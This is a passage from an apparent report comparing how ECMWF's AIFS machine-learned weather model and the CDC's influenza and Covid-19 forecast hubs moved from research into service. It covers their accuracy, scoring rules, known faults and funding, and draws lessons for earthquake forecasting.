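The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs one of the leading global weather models, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which calculates the weather from the equations of physics. Since 2023 ECMWF has also run the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network that learned from past weather how the atmosphere changes.

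*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. For a longer forecast, it uses its own output as the next input. The team trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, about 64,000 six-hourly states, and then on ECMWF's own records from 2016 to 2022, in runs of up to three days. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

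ECMWF ran the AIFS four times a day from October 2023 and published the forecasts while the IFS remained the official system. *AIFS* (2024), the original paper, appeared in June 2024, eight months into the trial. On 25 February 2025 ECMWF made the AIFS fully operational, with the same round-the-clock support as the IFS. By then ECMWF had published roughly 2,000 trial forecasts.

Moldovan and colleagues tested the updated version on data from 2023, which it had not been trained on. Earthquake forecasters would call this a pseudo-prospective test. In the medium range, several days ahead, the model gained 12 to 24 hours over the IFS, so its six-day forecast was about as accurate as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days. ECMWF's routine checks of the live forecasts gave similar results, with medium-range errors typically 5–15% lower than those of the IFS (Haiden and Chevallier, *Forecast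 performance 2025*). The AIFS located tropical cyclones more accurately but made them too weak. A version that produces many alternative forecasts, in service since July 2025, improved on its physics-based counterpart by up to 25% for some conditions high in the atmosphere but did worse on wind speed near the ground (Lang and Magnusson, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*).

### Why a good score can hide a bad forecast

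The weak cyclones arise partly because the team trained the main model to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of 20 mm for the first town and none for the second is either perfect or wrong by 20 mm in both places, so its total squared error is 0 or 800, and 400 on average. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns always has a total squared error of 200. The blurred forecast scores better, although it describes weather that cannot happen. Moldovan and colleagues found that the model forecast too few daily rainfall totals above 10 mm and too few completely clear or completely overcast skies.

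ECMWF publishes a list of such faults, *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*. One entry describes rain that the model forecast day after day at the same few points, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia, even under clear skies. The amounts were usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. The developers traced the fault to soil moisture, which had so much weight in training that the network learned a false link between wet ground and rain. They cut the weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model. The new version went live on 31 July 2025, five months after the launch (ECMWF, 2025). The average scores hardly changed. Maps of accumulated rain had exposed the fault, because the totals kept growing at the same points.

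### The 2026 upgrade

The AIFS starts each forecast from the "analysis", an estimate of the current atmosphere that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a short IFS forecast. When ECMWF prepared a major upgrade of the IFS for 2026, the analysis changed too. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in the old AIFS's temperature forecasts then rose by up to 20%, although its neural network had not changed.

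ECMWF therefore retrained the network before the upgrade. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using five months of trial data from the new IFS. Ending the training with only the new data either overfitted the network or taught it too little. Mixing the new data with older records worked better. Both upgraded systems went live on 12 May 2026, after users had several months to try test data (ECMWF, *Confirmation*, 2026).

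The new AIFS's temperature errors over the Arctic were up to 30% higher than the old version's had been before the upgrade when ECMWF measured both against its own analyses. The gap was smaller against observations. The errors probably rose because the trial data included only one northern winter month and the new IFS treats snow on sea ice differently. The new AIFS was also less blurred than the old one but scored slightly worse on average error. Chantry and colleagues still considered it more useful. Their judgement follows Murphy's distinction between quality and value, but they give no evidence from users' decisions.

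In May 2026 ECMWF also stopped running several external experimental models, including Aurora and FourCastNet (ECMWF, *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2*, 2026). Its research is now moving in two directions. In November it began to show real-time forecasts that a network makes directly from observations, without an analysis, which could free the network from changes in the IFS (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). On 4 December it announced experimental AIFS forecasts for up to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). ECMWF also plans to give users six months with the next version of the IFS before it goes live (ECMWF slides, 2026).

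### Influenza: from a contest to a shared forecast

Epidemic forecasters developed a way to move research into service much later than weather forecasters did. In late 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) offered a prize for the best forecast of the coming influenza season. Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues (2016) reported in *Results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* that nine teams submitted 13 sets of forecasts. In the first round, in early December, only one of the 13 predicted the season's peak to within a week.

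The CDC repeated the challenge every season under the name FluSight, and it became a weekly exercise. Teams forecast the same quantities for the same places, and everyone could see the scores. They also used the same file format, which made their models easy to combine. For the 2017–18 season, four groups pooled 21 models and weighted them by their performance in earlier seasons. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.*, found that this ensemble came second overall in the challenge, ahead of all its component models and the simple average of all the models in the challenge.

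Unlike the Californian earthquake hybrids, the influenza weights held up on new data, probably because they were based on seven seasons of weekly figures for the whole country and its ten health regions. Influenza also follows a similar course each winter, which helps weights from one year work in the next.

### The Covid-19 hub: deaths and cases

In April 2020, a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the CDC applied the same method to Covid-19. Each week, teams sent the COVID-19 Forecast Hub a set of ranges for the coming weeks, such as the range that should contain the number of deaths with 80% probability. The hub scored these ranges with a penalty that rewards narrow ranges but punishes misses:

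penalty = width of the range + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside it

Here α is the probability that the outcome falls outside the range, so 2/α is 10 for an 80% range. Suppose a team gives an 80% range of 100 to 200 deaths. If 150 people die, the penalty is 100. If 230 die, it is 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. A wider range of 50 to 250 would have a penalty of 200 in both cases. The weighted interval score averages such penalties over several ranges and adds a penalty for the central estimate.

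From July 2020, the hub's ensemble took the median of the teams' forecasts, so one outlying model could not shift it far. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecast of deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Of the 27 individual models that took part regularly, about a third failed to beat a naive baseline.

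Case forecasts did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams. While cases were climbing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so forecasters can see many of them coming, but they have no similar early signal for new cases. The CDC stopped showing case forecasts on its website around the end of 2021. Most case models had beaten the naive baseline over the whole period, so a service that looked only at average scores could have kept them.

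The influenza forecasts had a similar weakness when they returned after the pandemic's first waves. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second. The ensemble ranked second and then fifth, and it too struggled when hospital admissions changed quickly.

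The evidence that health officials used these forecasts is weaker than the evidence about their accuracy. The CDC organised the work, chose what to forecast and published the results every week, so officials certainly received them. Cramer and colleagues name hospital staffing, school closures and the distribution of medical supplies as decisions that such forecasts inform, but they measured accuracy and did not track any decisions. The review of Wellington's brick facades, which reports the number of buildings and the costs, documents the use of a forecast better than these evaluations do.

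### Outcomes, speed and money

The three fields differ most in how often reality marks a forecaster's work.

| | Weather | Influenza in the United States | Earthquakes in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes to score | New observations worldwide every few hours | One figure per place per week in season | About 54 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or larger a year |
| The events that matter most | Many severe storms a year | One main peak a year | One earthquake of magnitude 6 or larger every two years or so |
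| How soon a large error shows | Within days | Within weeks, or after the peak | After years, for large earthquakes |
| Who pays for the crossing | Weather agencies and their research laboratories | The CDC, with much work by university teams | Geological surveys, from fixed budgets |

The counts for weather and influenza overstate the evidence, because neighbouring places and successive days or weeks resemble each other. If the weather over a region changes completely about every five days, a year contains about 73 independent tests there, which is still plenty. The problem is more serious for influenza, because activity in all the states may rise and fall together. A model tested over seven seasons has been tested on only seven national peaks, which provides little evidence of how it would perform in a pandemic.

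The speed of detection also depends on the size of the error. If a model gives a 20% chance of rain on days when the true chance is 30%, a tester needs about 140 such days to have a good chance of noticing. A national service with many stations far apart collects them within weeks. Correcting the false rain in the AIFS took five months from launch, much of it spent finding the cause and retraining the model.

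None of the fields has secure funding for moving research into service. ECMWF's member states fund both research and forecasting in one organisation, and the same people can follow a model from the first experiment to the live service. In the United States, ProbSevere's developers work at a cooperative institute, a university centre that NOAA supports. The administration has proposed closing NOAA's research office and ending funding for such institutes and the agency's weather laboratories. NOAA argues that this would "align research closer to operations", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Congress rejected the closure for fiscal year 2026, and the administration proposed it again for 2027, as Balanced Weather's *White House releases FY27 budget* reports. Moving a few projects into the Weather Service might bring them into use sooner, but the closure would also remove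 many of the people who start new ones.

The CDC began with a single prize and relied on teams that had other funding. In 2023 it committed more than $260 million over five years to a national network for outbreak modelling. Contests are a cheap way to find good models, but a university team can drop out when a grant ends or a student graduates, and the ensemble then loses that team's model.

### What earthquake forecasters can borrow

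Replaying past events may be the most useful idea to take from the testbed. Magnitude 7 earthquakes are too rare for emergency managers in Los Angeles to practise on one each spring, but a team could replay Ridgecrest hour by hour, with a forecaster issuing updates and a city official deciding what to close. The replay would need to use the earthquake catalogue as it stood at each moment, including its gaps. It would also show how officials respond to a probability that comes without a warning. The emergency managers of 2015 looked for a warning in the percentages because their plans required one, and many officials who receive earthquake forecasts have similar plans.

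Public lists of known model problems would be easy for earthquake agencies to copy. Scientists at the USGS and GNS have described their models' weaknesses in journal articles and talks, but a mayor or engineer is unlikely to find them there. On a short web page, an agency could explain that its forecast may be too low during a swarm or in the first day after a large earthquake, and describe what it is doing about the problem.

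ECMWF's 2026 upgrade closely parallels GeoNet's planned move to a new magnitude scale, because in both cases a change in the input can degrade an unchanged model. ECMWF produced months of data in the new form, retrained on a mixture of old and new, and switched both systems on the same day. GNS could similarly recalculate magnitudes for part of its old catalogue and refit its models before the switch. The Arctic errors show why the choice of data matters. If the recalculated sample lacked a large aftershock sequence, the refitted model would be weakest during such sequences, when people need it most.

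Running two models in parallel would work only partly for earthquake forecasting. California has enough moderate earthquakes to test the software, so crashes, late forecasts and impossible values would show up quickly. The trial would be a much weaker test of skill. In sixteen months, the length of the AIFS trial, there would be about 72 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or larger and probably no more than one of magnitude 6. Those 72 would be enough to confirm an average gain of roughly 0.24 per earthquake, but many real improvements are smaller. Agencies considering a new earthquake model must therefore accept more uncertainty than ECMWF did.

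For the same reason, neural networks' success with weather is a poor guide to how well they will forecast large earthquakes. The AIFS learned from some 64,000 states of the whole atmosphere, each containing many storms at different stages, whereas Zhu's QuakeGen had 2,046 aftershock sequences. Small earthquakes supply many more examples, but using a network trained on them to forecast large ones still requires assuming that large ones behave the same way, an assumption also built into ETAS.

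Earthquake forecasters can learn more from how the epidemic hubs were organised than from their formats and scoring, since CSEP already had both. A public agency chose the targets, collected forecasts from outside teams every week and published a combined result under its own name. CSEP collected models similarly, but its forecasts went to testers. An agency such as the USGS could invite outside teams to send forecasts during a sequence and combine them into an ensemble, as long as it kept the weights close to equal until it had far more data than the Californian hybrids did. Another precaution would be to score quiet and active periods separately, because the hub's case forecasts failed when cases rose quickly, and averaging over quiet periods would hide the same failure in an earthquake model.
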